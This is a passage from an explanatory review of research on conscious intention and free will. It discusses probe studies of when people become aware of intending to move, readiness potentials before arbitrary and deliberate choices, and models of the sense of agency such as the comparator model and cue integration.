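The researchers then counted how often tones had sounded at each moment before the movements people made. If people had ignored every tone, tones would have been about equally common at all times before a movement. But if a tone sounded while they were preparing to move, they cancelled the movement, so that tone wasn't counted. The count therefore dips over the period in which people could tell that they were preparing and could still stop. Matsuhashi and Hallett called the start of the dip T, and took it as the time when the intention first became available to the person.

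Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, estimate T at 1,420 ms before movement, compared with about 200 ms for Libet's W. Verbaarschot and colleagues found that people cancelled movements consistently between 1.4 and 0.65 seconds beforehand, and they count three independent investigations that agree on this range. In Libet's main series, the RP began 550 ms before the muscles became active, so an intention at 1,420 ms would come well before the RP. This comparison is loose, because in other experiments the RP starts as early as two seconds before movement.

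Matsuhashi and Hallett explained the difference between T and W by proposing that preparation rises through two thresholds. Once it crosses the lower, "latent" threshold, people can tell they are about to move, but only if something draws their attention to it. When it crosses the higher, "spontaneous" threshold, they notice the intention without prompting. On this model, the probe detects the first crossing and the clock detects the second, so both methods could be accurate.

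Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, had the same people do both the clock and probe tasks, and again found that the probe put the intention earlier. They thought it implausible that the two tasks evoked different intentions, because the movement was identical, and concluded that intending is a process which the two methods catch at different phases. The identical movement is weak evidence that the intentions were the same, since people can make the same movement with different intentions. A volunteer listening for a tone that may tell her to cancel has a reason to plan her movement earlier than a volunteer watching a clock.

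### What T assumes

In another 2025 paper, *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz question whether T marks the start of an intention. The method assumes that people can tell instantly whether they are preparing, and that checking does not disturb the preparation. Suppose the check takes 300 ms. If preparation starts 1.1 seconds before movement, someone could hear a tone 1.4 seconds before, finish checking just as preparation starts, and cancel. T would then be 300 ms too early. There is also reason to doubt the second assumption, since probes have been found to make people act sooner.

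It is also unclear whether latent awareness is awareness. If someone asks whether your shoes are tight, you can usually answer at once, but you may not have been conscious of your shoes until then. Gavenas and colleagues point out that, in the same way, people who check could find that they are preparing to move without having been aware of it before. T would then show that people can find out about a coming movement a second or more in advance, but not that they already had a conscious intention. A sceptic could therefore accept an early T and still hold that the movement began unconsciously.

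The sceptic would have to concede, though, that if people can find out they are about to move while they can still stop, the preparation is open to conscious control in a way that a wholly hidden process would not be.

### Does a readiness potential go with a "yes"?

If the RP reflects the preparation that people detect when asked, it should be stronger before probes to which they answer "yes". Two experiments supported this. In the first, reported in *Latent awareness* (Parés-Pujolràs, Kim and colleagues, 2019), people moved at their own pace and a visual cue sometimes appeared at a random time. They pressed a key if they felt they were actively preparing a movement when the cue appeared, and ignored it otherwise. RP-like activity was stronger before the cues they responded to. The researchers concluded that people can become aware of an intention at a relatively early stage of preparation,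 and that the RP is specifically associated with this experience.

The second experiment, reported in *Preparation and execution of voluntary action both contribute to awareness of intention* (Schultze-Kraft, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues, 2020), used a computer program to time the cue. The program monitored people's EEG and triggered the cue either when it detected an RP or when there was none. The cue told people to move or not to move, and they then reported whether they had felt about to move when it appeared. They were more likely to say yes if the program had detected an RP, and also if they had just moved, although the question was about the moment before they moved. They were most likely to say yes when an RP came before the cue and a movement followed shortly after it.

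The probe method is supposed to prevent people's reports from being influenced by having just moved. In the 2019 experiment, movement could still have contaminated the reports in another way, because people answered "yes" by pressing a key. If the cue appeared a tenth of a second before someone was going to press anyway, they would have pressed, and the researchers would have counted this as a report of awareness. An RP precedes such presses whether or not the person is aware of anything.

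### Removing the presses that people could not stop

Gavenas and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these cases. They tested 24 students and analysed the 20 who showed an RP. On each trial, a student waited roughly three seconds without counting, then pressed the space bar with the right hand whenever they felt like it. If a tone sounded first, they had to hold still. A second later they used the left hand to answer "Were you preparing to move when the tone occurred?" with yes, no or unsure.

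Sometimes people pressed despite the tone. The researchers counted a press within 200 ms of the tone as a failure to inhibit, because it came too soon for people to have been able to stop it. Of the trials with a tone, 24% were failures to inhibit, 27% ended in "yes", 40% in "no" and 9% in "unsure".

Before the failures, the EEG looked almost the same as before ordinary presses, with a clear RP. Before "yes" and "no" answers, there was only a slight negative slope, and it was no steeper for "yes". The researchers compared the voltage in the last 250 ms before the tone using a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. It was 0.091, so the data were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference between "yes" and "no" trials as if there was one. (The paper also prints a p-value of 0.004 for this comparison, which cannot be right for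 a t-value of 0.87.)

When they put the failures back in and counted them as "yes" answers, an RP-like buildup reappeared before "yes", as in the 2019 study. Parés-Pujolràs has also revised her interpretation. In 2023 she and her co-workers ran a new probe experiment in which people moved with one hand and reported their awareness with the other. RP-like activity was stronger before movements that people made without reporting awareness than before reports of awareness, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Gavenas and colleagues quote her team's suggestion that interrupted movements had confounded the earlier result.

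Contamination explains the 2020 study less fully, because people in it answered a question instead of pressing a key to show awareness. Gavenas and colleagues argue that a program can detect an RP only in its late stage, citing a study that predicted movements about 0.62 seconds ahead on average, with 78% accuracy. If they are right, most cues in the 2020 study would have come shortly before movement, and the link with awareness would hold only for the late part of the RP.

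The null result makes a large difference between "yes" and "no" trials unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one. Each student had only about 20 "yes" trials on average, and the comparison between "yes" trials and failures was inconclusive (a Bayes factor of 1.6).

### Answering from what happens next

Students were rarely unsure, and they were more likely to answer "yes" the longer they had waited. Gavenas and colleagues take both findings as evidence that students could do the task. The link with waiting time is not conclusive, because students with no access to their preparation could produce the same pattern by reasoning that they must be about ready by now. If the answers did draw on the process behind the RP, the researchers had to explain why the RP looked the same before "yes" and "no" answers.

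They simulated 10,000 trials of several models. In a model of the classic reading, a "yes" means that the unconscious decision has already started the RP, so the RP has to be larger before "yes" than before "no". A stochastic accumulator also produces a larger RP before "yes" if people answer according to how high the signal is when the tone sounds, because the signal's level carries over from moment to moment.

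In the best-fitting model, an accumulator, people answer according to whether the signal rises or falls in the 200 ms after the tone. The idea comes from research on confidence, in which people seem more confident in a decision if the evidence keeps mounting after they make it. With the accumulator's usual settings, noise typically moves the signal up or down by about 0.045 over 200 ms. A signal that starts 0.1 higher leaks faster, but this lowers its expected change by only 0.01. The signal's direction after the tone is therefore almost unrelated to its level before, so the average signals before "yes" and "no" nearly coincide. A linear accumulator cannot produce this result, because a signal that climbs in a straight line has the same slope before and after the tone.

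If the model is right, people use activity from just after the tone to answer a question about the moment it sounded. The probe would remove the influence of the movement, but the answer would still be slightly postdictive.

The evidence for the model is indirect. The model predicts that the EEG will go in different directions after the tone on "yes" and "no" trials. The recordings did not show this, though the brain's large response to the tone may have masked it. More importantly, every model fits the result if people base their answers on something unrelated to the RP, which Gavenas and colleagues consider more likely.

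Their main candidate is the beta rhythm, an oscillation of roughly 12 to 30 cycles a second that weakens over the motor cortex before a movement. In the lower half of that range, it was weaker before "yes" than before "no". A conventional test found the difference significant (p = 0.004), but the Bayes factor was 0.71, which favours neither hypothesis. So the evidence that students' answers did not depend on the early RP is stronger than the evidence for what they did depend on.

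### Interrupting people who are looking for a word

A volunteer who presses a space bar at an arbitrary moment has little to be aware of, so Huang and colleagues gave people something more definite to intend. In two experiments, 51 fluent touch-typists had a minute to type as many words as they could from each of 24 categories, such as animals. In some gaps between words, a tone sounded and the question "Were you about to type your next word?" appeared. If they typed "yes", they then had to type the word. Each person answered about 90 probes and said "yes" to roughly half.

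Huang and colleagues estimated when the next word would have come by modelling how long each person's gaps between words usually lasted and how much they lengthened as the minute went on. If a typist would normally take 2.8 seconds at that point in the minute, and the tone came one second into the gap, they placed the tone 1.8 seconds before the expected word. The closer the tone was to the expected word, the more often people said "yes". They took the point where 50% of answers were "yes" as the time of intention.

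On average, the estimated intention came 1,081 ms before the expected word in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 395 to 1,766 ms) and 1,295 ms before it in the second (771 to 1,819 ms). When the researchers used simulations to correct for bias in the estimates, the averages moved to 1,881 and 1,791 ms. Because the intervals are wide and the corrections large, the results support little more than the conclusion that people can report an intention earlier when interrupted than Libet's students did afterwards. The method also assigns the same expected time to a typist who has the word ready and to one who is still searching for it, although the first would probably have started typing sooner.

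In the second experiment, the researchers recorded EEG and had usable data from 26 people. RP-like activity was stronger over the second before the tone when people went on to say "yes" (d = 0.53, p = 0.006). The effect size d is the difference in standard deviations, and 0.53 is conventionally a medium effect. The test was one-tailed, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction, but the result would also be significant in a two-tailed test.

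Touch-typists use a fixed hand for each letter, so the word they named showed which hand they would have started with. This let Huang and colleagues look for the lateralized readiness potential (LRP), which differs between the hands. They found some lateralized activity before "yes" answers (d = −0.40, p = 0.03, one-tailed), though the result would narrowly miss significance in a two-tailed test. Six people had a faulty reference electrode. In a reanalysis of the other 20 with a different reference, the effect was only marginal (p = 0.08). Huang and colleagues call this modest evidence. If the effect holds up, it would be a signal specific to what people are about to do, the kind Jeay-Bizot urges researchers to look for instead of early signals.

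There are two reasons to be cautious about calling the RP-like activity an RP. It was strongest towards the front of the head. It was also larger than the RP before uninterrupted words, even though averaging around tones that came at varying times before the next word should have made it smaller. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tones tended to land in long gaps between words, since a randomly timed tone is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. RPs are larger when people have gone longer without acting, which could explain the difference in size.

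The tone also came only 0.62 seconds after the previous word on average, so the second before the tone often included the end of typing that word. The researchers checked for effects of the previous word and concluded that they could not explain the difference between "yes" and "no".

### Why the results differ

The four experiments asked nearly the same question, but they differed in what people were about to do and how they answered.

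| Study | Action | How people answered | Was RP-like activity linked to "yes"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues, 2019 | Movement at their own pace | Pressed a key if preparing | Yes |
| Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, 2020 | Movement at their own pace | Reported after moving or holding still | Yes |
| Gavenas and colleagues, 2025 | Key press at their own pace | Held still, then answered with the other hand | No |
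| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Typing a word of their choice | Typed yes or no, then the word | Yes |

Contamination by movements that people could not stop probably explains the first result but is unlikely to explain the last. Typists who could not stop would have typed part of a word instead of "yes" or "no". Answers other than "yes" or "no" made up only 2.4% of responses in the second experiment, and the researchers excluded them.

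The two studies also used different baselines. Gavenas and colleagues measured the voltage relative to its level 2.5 to 2 seconds before the tone, whereas Huang and colleagues measured it relative to the last 10 ms before the tone. For the same steady fall from 0 to −4 microvolts over the two seconds before a tone, the first method would give about −4 at the end, and the second would give +2 a second earlier and 0 at the end. Gavenas and colleagues also compared the slopes over the last second, which do not depend on a baseline, and still found no difference between "yes" and "no".

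The difference between a button press and a chosen word is a more promising explanation. The students in the 2025 experiment knew from the start of each trial that they would press the space bar, but not when. On the accumulator account, that moment isn't fixed until the signal crosses the threshold, so a student who checks whether she is preparing may find nothing definite. A typist either has a word in mind or doesn't, so her "yes" could mean that she has found one. The activity towards the front of the head could then reflect searching for the word or finding it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate finding a word from preparing to type it. If "yes" mainly means that typists have found a word, the estimate of more than a second applies to knowing *what* they will do, and the brain could still commit to moving much later.

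Huang and colleagues have good evidence against one sceptical claim, that people make up their intentions after acting, because their typists named a word they had not yet typed. A typist could still have thought of the word only on hearing the question and then said they had been about to type it, but this would not explain why brain activity already differed before the tone.

*Tuning into the brain* (2025) analyses five experiments that its authors had published earlier. It argues that people draw on the RP as a source of information when they judge and report whether they intend to move, and that in some experiments the RP may trigger the report. On this view, the RP need not cause either the action or the experience of intending it. The paper argues that signals like the RP are a useful sign of a coming movement because they are among the last stages of brain processing before it.

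This view fits the finding that people claim an intention more often when a program has detected an RP. It is harder to test against the other results. The RP-like difference appeared when people had a word in mind and not in Gavenas and colleagues' arbitrary key presses, although one might expect people to rely on such a signal most when they have little else to go on. A defender could reply that the students who held still had stopped before the informative last stage of the RP. That is consistent with the view, but it makes the early RP irrelevant to what people report.

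If people rely partly on the RP when they report an intention to move, the RP would have to start before W even if their conscious intention helped produce the movement. Libet's finding that the RP starts before W would then need a different interpretation.

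## Do the results apply to choices made for reasons?

The students in Libet's experiment had no reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than another, but premise 5 of the sceptical argument extends his result to ordinary choices, such as which job to take or whether to keep a promise. Most later experiments used equally arbitrary movements, so for a long time there was little evidence for or against the premise.

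### What the students had already decided

A person may have to decide whether to act, what to do and when to do it. Suppose a charity asks Ruth for a donation. She has to decide whether to give, how much to give, and whether to do it now or after lunch. A friend might praise or criticise her for the first two decisions, but probably not for the third.

The students in Libet's experiment had settled whether to move and which movement to make before the recording began. They had agreed to take part in a task that, as Frith and Haggard describe it, prescribed a simple hand movement and left only its timing to them. They could let a particular urge pass, but they still had to produce forty movements in each series. Cheron and Cebolla (2026) conclude in *The performance of mind* that the conscious intention to move was in place before the RP began, and that only awareness of the exact timing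 came late.

Mele argues that when someone has already formed a conscious intention to act later (a distal intention), the RP may reflect the brain carrying out that intention. Suppose Ruth decides at breakfast to post a letter on her way to work, and her hand goes to her bag as she nears the postbox. Brain activity just before her hand moves would not show that her brain had decided without her to post the letter.

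This suggestion fits the accumulator model, where the steady push comes from having agreed to move. But a distal intention does not explain why the movement came at one moment rather than another, and a sceptic can reply that this timing is what Libet measured. The sceptic can also ask what brain activity preceded the students' agreement to take part, but Libet's recordings cannot show this. At most, they support the claim that unconscious processes settle exactly when people do something they have already consciously decided to do. Showing whether distal intentions affect later behaviour requires separate evidence.

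### Choosing between charities

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared choices that mattered with choices that did not. The study recruited 20 people who were active in their communities and analysed data from 18. Participants first rated 50 real non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to support each with $1,000. They then saw two of the organisations at a time and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided.

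In deliberate blocks, the key a person pressed determined which organisation might receive $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, both might receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. The money was real, though a lottery determined which choices counted. Each person completed 360 trials, half of them deliberate. In half the trials of each kind, the two organisations' ratings were one point apart, making the choice hard, and in the other half they were at least four points apart. Occasional memory tests checked that people read the names even in arbitrary blocks.

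| Measure | Arbitrary choices | Deliberate choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to press | 0.99 s | 2.33 s |
| Choices that matched the earlier ratings | 52% | 91% |
| Average slope of the voltage in the last second (microvolts per second) | −1.9 | −0.28 |
| People with a clear downward slope | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Response times show that people followed the instructions. They took longer to make hard deliberate choices than easy ones (2.52 versus 2.13 seconds), but took equally long to make hard and easy arbitrary choices.

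An RP of about 2.5 microvolts preceded the arbitrary choices. Before deliberate choices, the voltage over the last half second did not differ significantly from zero, but the strength of the evidence that there was no RP at all depended on the analysis. The Bayes factors were inconclusive with the original baseline. With a baseline closer to the press, the factor was 0.33, meaning the data were about three times as likely if there was no RP than if there was one. The slopes gave stronger evidence that there was no RP, with Bayes factors of 0.09 for hard choices and 0.31 for easy ones. It is therefore safer to describe the RP before deliberate choices as much smaller than to say it was absent.

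The lateralized readiness potential (LRP), by contrast, was about the same in both conditions, so the motor cortex seems to have prepared the chosen hand in much the same way. The difference in the RP is hard to reconcile with the classic reading, because both kinds of trial ended in the same key press and a signal of the brain's decision to move should precede both. It is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Mele's suggestion, because people consciously intended from the start of every trial to press a key.

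### Two sources of a decision

Maoz and colleagues explain the difference by extending the stochastic accumulator. Their model has two parallel pairs of accumulators, with one accumulator in each pair for each charity. They place one pair, which they call the noise component, in the supplementary motor area, under the electrode that picks up the RP. The other pair is in an unspecified "Region X" and tracks value, so the preferred charity's accumulator receives stronger input. The first accumulator to reach 0.3 triggers the press, counting only the noise pair in arbitrary trials and only the value pair in deliberate trials.

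For easy deliberate choices, the best-fitting push was 0.23 for the preferred charity and 0.06 for the other, with a leak of 0.52. Without noise, the preferred charity's signal would rise towards 0.23/0.52 = 0.44 and cross the threshold after about 2.2 seconds, close to the 2.13 seconds people took. The other would level off at about 0.12 and never cross. For easy arbitrary choices, the pushes were nearly equal (0.24 and 0.21) and the noise was almost three times as large. The noise therefore has much more influence on which key is pressed, and it makes the signal cross after about one second instead of two.

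Averaging the noise pair backwards from its own crossing produces the familiar ramp. In deliberate trials the press follows a crossing in the other pair, when the noise pair could be at any level, so averaging backwards from the press gives only a slight slope. The researchers fitted the model to response times and choices, not to the EEG, so the match with the EEG is some evidence for the model. But they built in the crucial assumption that the noise pair stops triggering presses when a choice matters. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the model has no mechanism for this switch.

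### Could deliberation hide the readiness potential?

Each electrode records the sum of nearby brain activity. When people weigh evidence, a positive voltage builds up over the middle and back of the head and peaks around the response. If an RP of −2.5 microvolts coincided with a positive wave of +2, the electrode would record −0.5. Redmond O'Connell, who reviewed the paper, raised this possibility because his group had found the two signals interfering with each other in a perceptual task. In that task, an RP-like signal did accompany deliberate decisions.

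Maoz and colleagues tested the masking idea with a current-source-density analysis, which sharpens the scalp map so that overlapping signals are easier to separate. They saw neither an RP nor the positive wave before deliberate choices. O'Connell's group had separated the two signals with the same kind of analysis, so this result counts against masking, though not decisively, because the researchers judged the maps by eye in a small sample. The normal LRP does not help settle the question, because the LRP would leave out a positive wave common to both sides of the head.

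Another reviewer pointed out that the charity names evoked a slow negative shift roughly 0.6 to 1.2 seconds after they appeared. People made most arbitrary presses at about that time and most deliberate presses later, so the shift could have inflated the RP in arbitrary trials alone. Maoz and colleagues replied that the voltages evoked by the names reached about 1 microvolt, which could account for only part of the 2.5 microvolts. The difference in the RP also remained when they compared each person's faster deliberate trials with their slower arbitrary ones, which cut the gap in response times to 230 ms.

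Even if the RP is absent before deliberate choices, those choices might still begin unconsciously. Maoz and colleagues did not ask people when they became aware of deciding, and they expect other brain activity to precede deliberate choices. Activity in Region X might also start before awareness. Their result removes one reason for believing premise 5 but does not show that the premise is false.

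### Larger stakes

The difference between arbitrary and deliberate choices has not appeared consistently across studies. *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. Its 50 participants squeezed a left or right handgrip to choose between packages of virtual paint, which earned them money in some blocks and nothing in others. The RP averaged about 1.5 microvolts before rewarded choices and 1.0 before unrewarded ones. The Bayes factors for this difference and the matching difference in slope were between 2 and 4, which is modest evidence. The RP was about the same size whether the rewarded choice was easy or hard, so it seemed to depend on having a goal rather than on how much people deliberated.

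Force may explain some of this. People squeezed slightly harder when money was at stake (35% of their own range, compared with 32%), and Becerra-Casillas and colleagues found that the RP grows with the load on the muscles. Pech and colleagues interpret the harder squeeze as a sign of stronger volition, but the extra force could have enlarged the RP even if people decided in the same way.

They also describe two earlier experiments that found no significant difference. In one, 21 people played a game to save a fictional whale and 20 others played a version without a goal. In the other, 29 people gave moral judgements, either believing or not believing that these would be used in real criminal trials. Neither analysis could show whether there was no difference or whether there were too few people to detect one.

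In *To jump or not to jump*, Nann, Cohen and colleagues (2019) used portable EEG to record two 19-year-old cliff divers as they bungee jumped from a 192-metre platform near Innsbruck. Neither had bungee jumped before the study. They could back out at any time, and both reported strong inner resistance before each jump. Unlike volunteers in a laboratory, they could not treat the decision whether to act as settled in advance. Nann and colleagues compared 15 of one man's jumps and 12 of the other's with jumps from one metre.

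The RP peaked at about −21 microvolts before the bungee jumps and −20 before the low jumps, and it began more than a second before movement in both. This is good evidence that an RP can precede a frightening act that a person could still refuse, but it does little to show that fear and risk make no difference. The second diver's standard errors imply that the true difference between the two kinds of jump could be as large as about 14 microvolts in either direction, two thirds of the whole signal. Nann and colleagues also report correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 between the curves for high and low jumps, but any two smooth ramps that fall towards a movement will correlate strongly. The two divers were also young men used to jumping from heights, so they may not be typical.

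These results fit together if the RP depends less on whether a choice matters than on whether its timing is left open. Someone choosing between charities presses the key as soon as she decides, so her deliberation determines when she moves. A diver who has resolved to jump still has to pick a moment. In Pech and colleagues' experiment, the handgrips did not respond for the first second, so people who decided quickly also had to pick a moment, even when money was at stake. Researchers could test this directly by having people choose a charity for good reasons and then press the key whenever they like.

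### Is an arbitrary choice the purest kind?

One argument for studying pointless movements is that, if a completely free act must not be determined by anything external, reasons seem to threaten freedom. In the charity experiment, people chose the organisation they had rated higher in 99% of easy deliberate trials, so anyone who knew their ratings could have predicted those choices almost perfectly. A student deciding when to flex a wrist has no such reason to pick one moment over another.

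Maoz and colleagues reply that disputes about free will are mostly about moral responsibility, and that it seems meaningless to praise or blame someone for an arbitrary choice. If Ruth takes the left of two identical tins from a shelf, she can be held responsible for taking a tin, but not for which one she took.

Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, use Isaiah Berlin's distinction between "freedom from" and "freedom to" to describe the disagreement. Neuroscientists have usually studied "freedom from", by treating an action as intentional if no external stimulus triggered it. They have said much less about "freedom to", the ability to set and pursue goals. Bonicalzi and Haggard add that an intention need not take effect at the moment the movement starts. When a court convicts someone of assault, it judges the whole act, and the exact movement that carried out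 the intention matters little.

This reply works best for people who think that acting freely means acting on one's reasons. Some libertarians instead locate freedom in choices that a person's reasons leave open. But those are usually hard choices between things the person cares about, so the hard charity choices are a closer model for them than wrist flicks, which have nothing at stake. The RP was as weak before the hard charity choices as before the easy ones.

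### What people call free

Surveys suggest that many people do not share the philosophers' preference for reasoned choices. In *Responsibility Without Freedom?*, Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019) gave 133 people, mostly young and well educated, short stories about a man who chose a job contract or a pen, either after pondering or spontaneously. One group rated how free each action was, from 0 to 100, and the other rated how responsible he was for it.

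Pondering lowered the average published score for freedom across the stories from 72 to 64 but raised the average for responsibility from 72 to 88. The paper also reports that people held the character more responsible when the choice had consequences for his life, but that finding is doubtful because its table of averages shows no such effect (80 with consequences and 81 without).

Vierkant and colleagues conclude that, on the ordinary understanding of freedom and responsibility, Libet's movements count as free but the experiments do not bear on responsibility. The first conclusion is a good reason not to dismiss wrist flicks as unfree. The second goes too far, because respondents still rated responsibility for spontaneous acts at 72 out of 100.

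Other results suggest that people's judgments depend on what they are asked. In the two studies in *Diverging lay intuitions about concepts related to free will* (2022), people attributed high levels of free will, freedom and control to both arbitrary and deliberate choices. When one option was clearly better, they thought the person was less able to decide otherwise, yet they rated such choices as freer than hard ones. They do not seem to equate freedom with the ability to choose differently.

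Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too* describes a survey of more than 600 people, who tended to see meaningful and meaningless choices as equally free. The article contrasts this with the brain recordings. But respondents rated how free a choice was, not what happened in the brain beforehand, and two choices could be equally free even if a readiness potential preceded only one of them.

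## How does the feeling of controlling an action arise?

Libet's experiment concerns the feeling of intending to move. A second argument that conscious will is an illusion starts from mistakes in the sense of agency, like the one Ruth would make if a motor opened her window. Evaluating this argument requires understanding how the brain produces the feeling of control, including in the many cases when the feeling is correct.

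### Comparing a prediction with what happens

The most influential account is the comparator model. Haggard traces the idea to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who asked why the world seems to stay still when people move their eyes, although its image slides across the retina. Helmholtz argued that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict this motion and cancels it before the person becomes aware of it. If you gently push the side of your eye with a finger, the image moves without a command to the eye muscles, so the world seems to jump.

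Suppose Ruth reaches for the window handle. According to the model:

1. Her brain sends a command to the muscles of her arm.
2. It also sends a copy of the command, the efference copy, to an internal model, a system that has learned what such commands usually lead to.
3. The internal model predicts the path her arm will take.
4. Signals from her eyes, skin and joints carry information about the path it actually takes.
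5. Her brain subtracts one from the other. If nothing is left over, she experiences the movement as her own.

If someone bumps her elbow on the way, the actual path departs from the predicted one and her sense of agency weakens.

The same mechanism could explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves. When Ruth strokes her own palm, her brain can predict the touch from the command and cancel much of the sensation. When a friend strokes it, her brain has no command to predict from, so she feels the touch at full strength. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith proposed this explanation in 1998, and researchers have since used the weakening of self-produced sensations as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

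Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014) describe more direct tests in *From action intentions to action effects*. People move a joystick while watching a virtual hand on a screen, and the experimenters sometimes delay the hand's movement or change its direction. The larger the mismatch, the less people feel that the movement is theirs and the more readily they attribute it to someone else.

Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control, the conviction that an outside force is moving their body. On the comparator account, the patient's command and movement may be normal while the prediction is missing or wrong. The arm goes where the patient meant it to go, but the sensation is not cancelled, so the movement feels as if someone else had caused it. If so, these patients should find their own touch more ticklish than other people find theirs.

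A failed prediction is unlikely to be enough to cause a delusion, though. A tennis player who mishits a serve gets a large mismatch but feels clumsy rather than controlled by someone else. Even a patient who feels "I didn't do that" need not believe that a neighbour is moving his arm. Explaining that belief requires an account of how patients interpret their strange experiences, which the comparator does not provide.

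### What a match leaves out

Haggard points out that when everything goes to plan, the model's comparison yields zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of control. People also keep noticing the results of their actions when those results are predictable. In Haggard's example, a cook makes a soufflé precisely in order to taste it. One answer is that agency is the default, and people notice it only when a mismatch interrupts it. This fits how faint the feeling usually is, but it leaves little that the feeling could consist of.

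A second problem is that researchers devised the model for bodily movements and then extended it to events outside the body. Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, point out that evidence is mixed on whether the brain uses efference copies to predict such events. People can also feel agency over a movement that someone else makes, when they have sent no command themselves.

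People's sense of control can depend on how well they succeed at a task, as well as on how closely the results match their actions. In a 2015 experiment by Wen and co-workers, people pressed keys to steer a dot to a target, and the computer ignored some of their presses, which sometimes helped them to reach it. When the dot responded after a long delay, people rated their control higher when they were more successful, even though fewer of their key presses moved the dot. In a 2007 study by Metcalfe and Greene, by contrast, ratings depended mostly on how well a cursor followed participants' movements, whether or not it seemed to be hitting more targets.

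Charalampaki and colleagues tried to compare the two kinds of agency on equal terms. Forty people threw a virtual ball on a rope at a target twice in a row, and on one throw the experimenters distorted either the picture of the movement or the path of the ball. People said which throw they had controlled more, then rated their confidence. On average, their confidence tracked their accuracy equally well for movements and for ball paths. But people who were good at judging their own accuracy for movements were not especially good at it for ball paths, which suggests two partly separate processes. The researchers are cautious about this result because the analysis was exploratory and 40 people are too few to rule out a modest correlation.

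### Feeling in control because the choice was easy

The comparison can happen only after the movement produces sensations. Chambon and colleagues argue that some of the sense of agency arises earlier, while the brain is selecting what to do.

Their main evidence is an experiment by Dorit Wenke, Stephen Fleming and Patrick Haggard (2010). People pressed a left or right key to match an arrow on a screen. Just before the arrow appeared, another one flashed too briefly for them to notice. This prime pointed either the same way as the visible arrow or the opposite way. A coloured patch appeared after each press, and its colour depended on whether the press agreed with the prime, not on the prime or the key alone. At the end of each block, people rated how much control they had felt over each colour.

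Wenke, Fleming and Haggard found that participants pressed faster when the prime matched the press, and felt more control over the colours that followed. The comparator model has trouble explaining the greater feeling of control, because participants could predict the colours equally well whether or not the prime matched. The researchers concluded that people feel most in control when they select an action easily and without conflict.

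Chambon and Haggard tested whether people inferred that they were in control from noticing that they had been quick. They lengthened the pause before the visible arrow, which reverses the primes' usual effect on speed. Primes that agreed with the press now made people slower and more prone to error, yet people still felt more control after them. So the feeling depended on how easily they selected the action, not on how well they performed it.

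Hidden primes also affect perception. *Subliminal action priming modulates the perceived intensity of sensory action consequences* reports that a tone sounds quieter when the press that causes it matches a hidden prime. Self-produced touch similarly feels weaker, so action selection may influence the process that the comparator model describes.

People in these experiments had no more real control after an easy selection than after a difficult one, and Chambon and colleagues call the stronger feeling of control after easy selections an illusion of control. They suggest that the brain might rely on ease because, in everyday life, someone who knows straight away what to do usually knows what will happen next. For example, someone might type a password without thinking on their own keyboard but hesitate on a foreign one, where they are more likely to get it wrong.

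In these experiments, people selected an action by following a visible arrow that indicated which key to press. This limits what the evidence shows about free will. The experiments do not test whether a person deliberating between two jobs feels less in control because the decision is hard.

### Weighing one cue against another

If predictions, ease of selection and outcomes all contribute, the brain needs some way to combine them. Pryke, Jayachandran and Martin (2025), in *The causal neural substrates underpinning prospective and retrospective sense of agency*, describe the theory of cue integration, on which each cue counts in proportion to its reliability. The idea is easiest to state for estimates of a single quantity, such as the time of an action. Suppose one cue gives the estimate $x_1$ with variance $\sigma_1^2$ and another gives $x_2$ with variance $\sigma_2^2$. If their errors are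 independent, the most precise weighted average is

$$\hat{x} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose Ruth presses a key and a bell rings. A prediction from her motor command places the press at 0 ms, with a variance of 1 in arbitrary units, and an inference from the bell places it at 100 ms, with a variance of 4. The reliability of each estimate is the inverse of its variance, so the reliabilities are 1/1 = 1 and 1/4 = 0.25, which sum to 1.25. The prediction therefore gets a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the inference a weight of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20 ms. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, lower than that of either estimate alone.

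If the prediction becomes much noisier, with a variance of 16, the weights swap to 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimate moves to 80 ms. Pryke and colleagues note that internal signals are usually the least noisy cue, but outside information can outweigh or replace them.

This could help explain why psychosis can produce errors in both directions. A patient whose internal predictions are unreliable would rely heavily on outside events. He might feel that his own movement was someone else's when the situation made that seem likely, or that he had caused a passing car to stop when the timing fit. But the formula applies only loosely to the feeling of control. A press happens at a time that can be measured in milliseconds, and two cues can give times for it that differ by a measurable amount. Nobody has shown that the feeling of control is the same sort of quantity, with a variance for each cue.

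In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) set up conflicts between cues in an experiment with the man from the study of reported intentions, whose brain implant moved his hand. They asked him to try to make one of four hand movements. The stimulating sleeve then produced either that movement or its opposite, such as opening the hand instead of closing it. A virtual hand laid over his real one also showed either the intended movement or its opposite. After each trial, he said whether he had generated the movement.

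When what he saw and what he felt both matched his attempt, he almost always said yes, and when neither matched he almost always said no, as the comparator model predicts. In about 210 trials, only one of the two matched. His answers on these trials depended on where a rhythm of about 8 cycles a second in his motor cortex was in its cycle, but not on the rhythm's strength. The difference was clearest about a quarter of a second before the hand moved, when "yes" and "no" trials tended to be at opposite points in the cycle.

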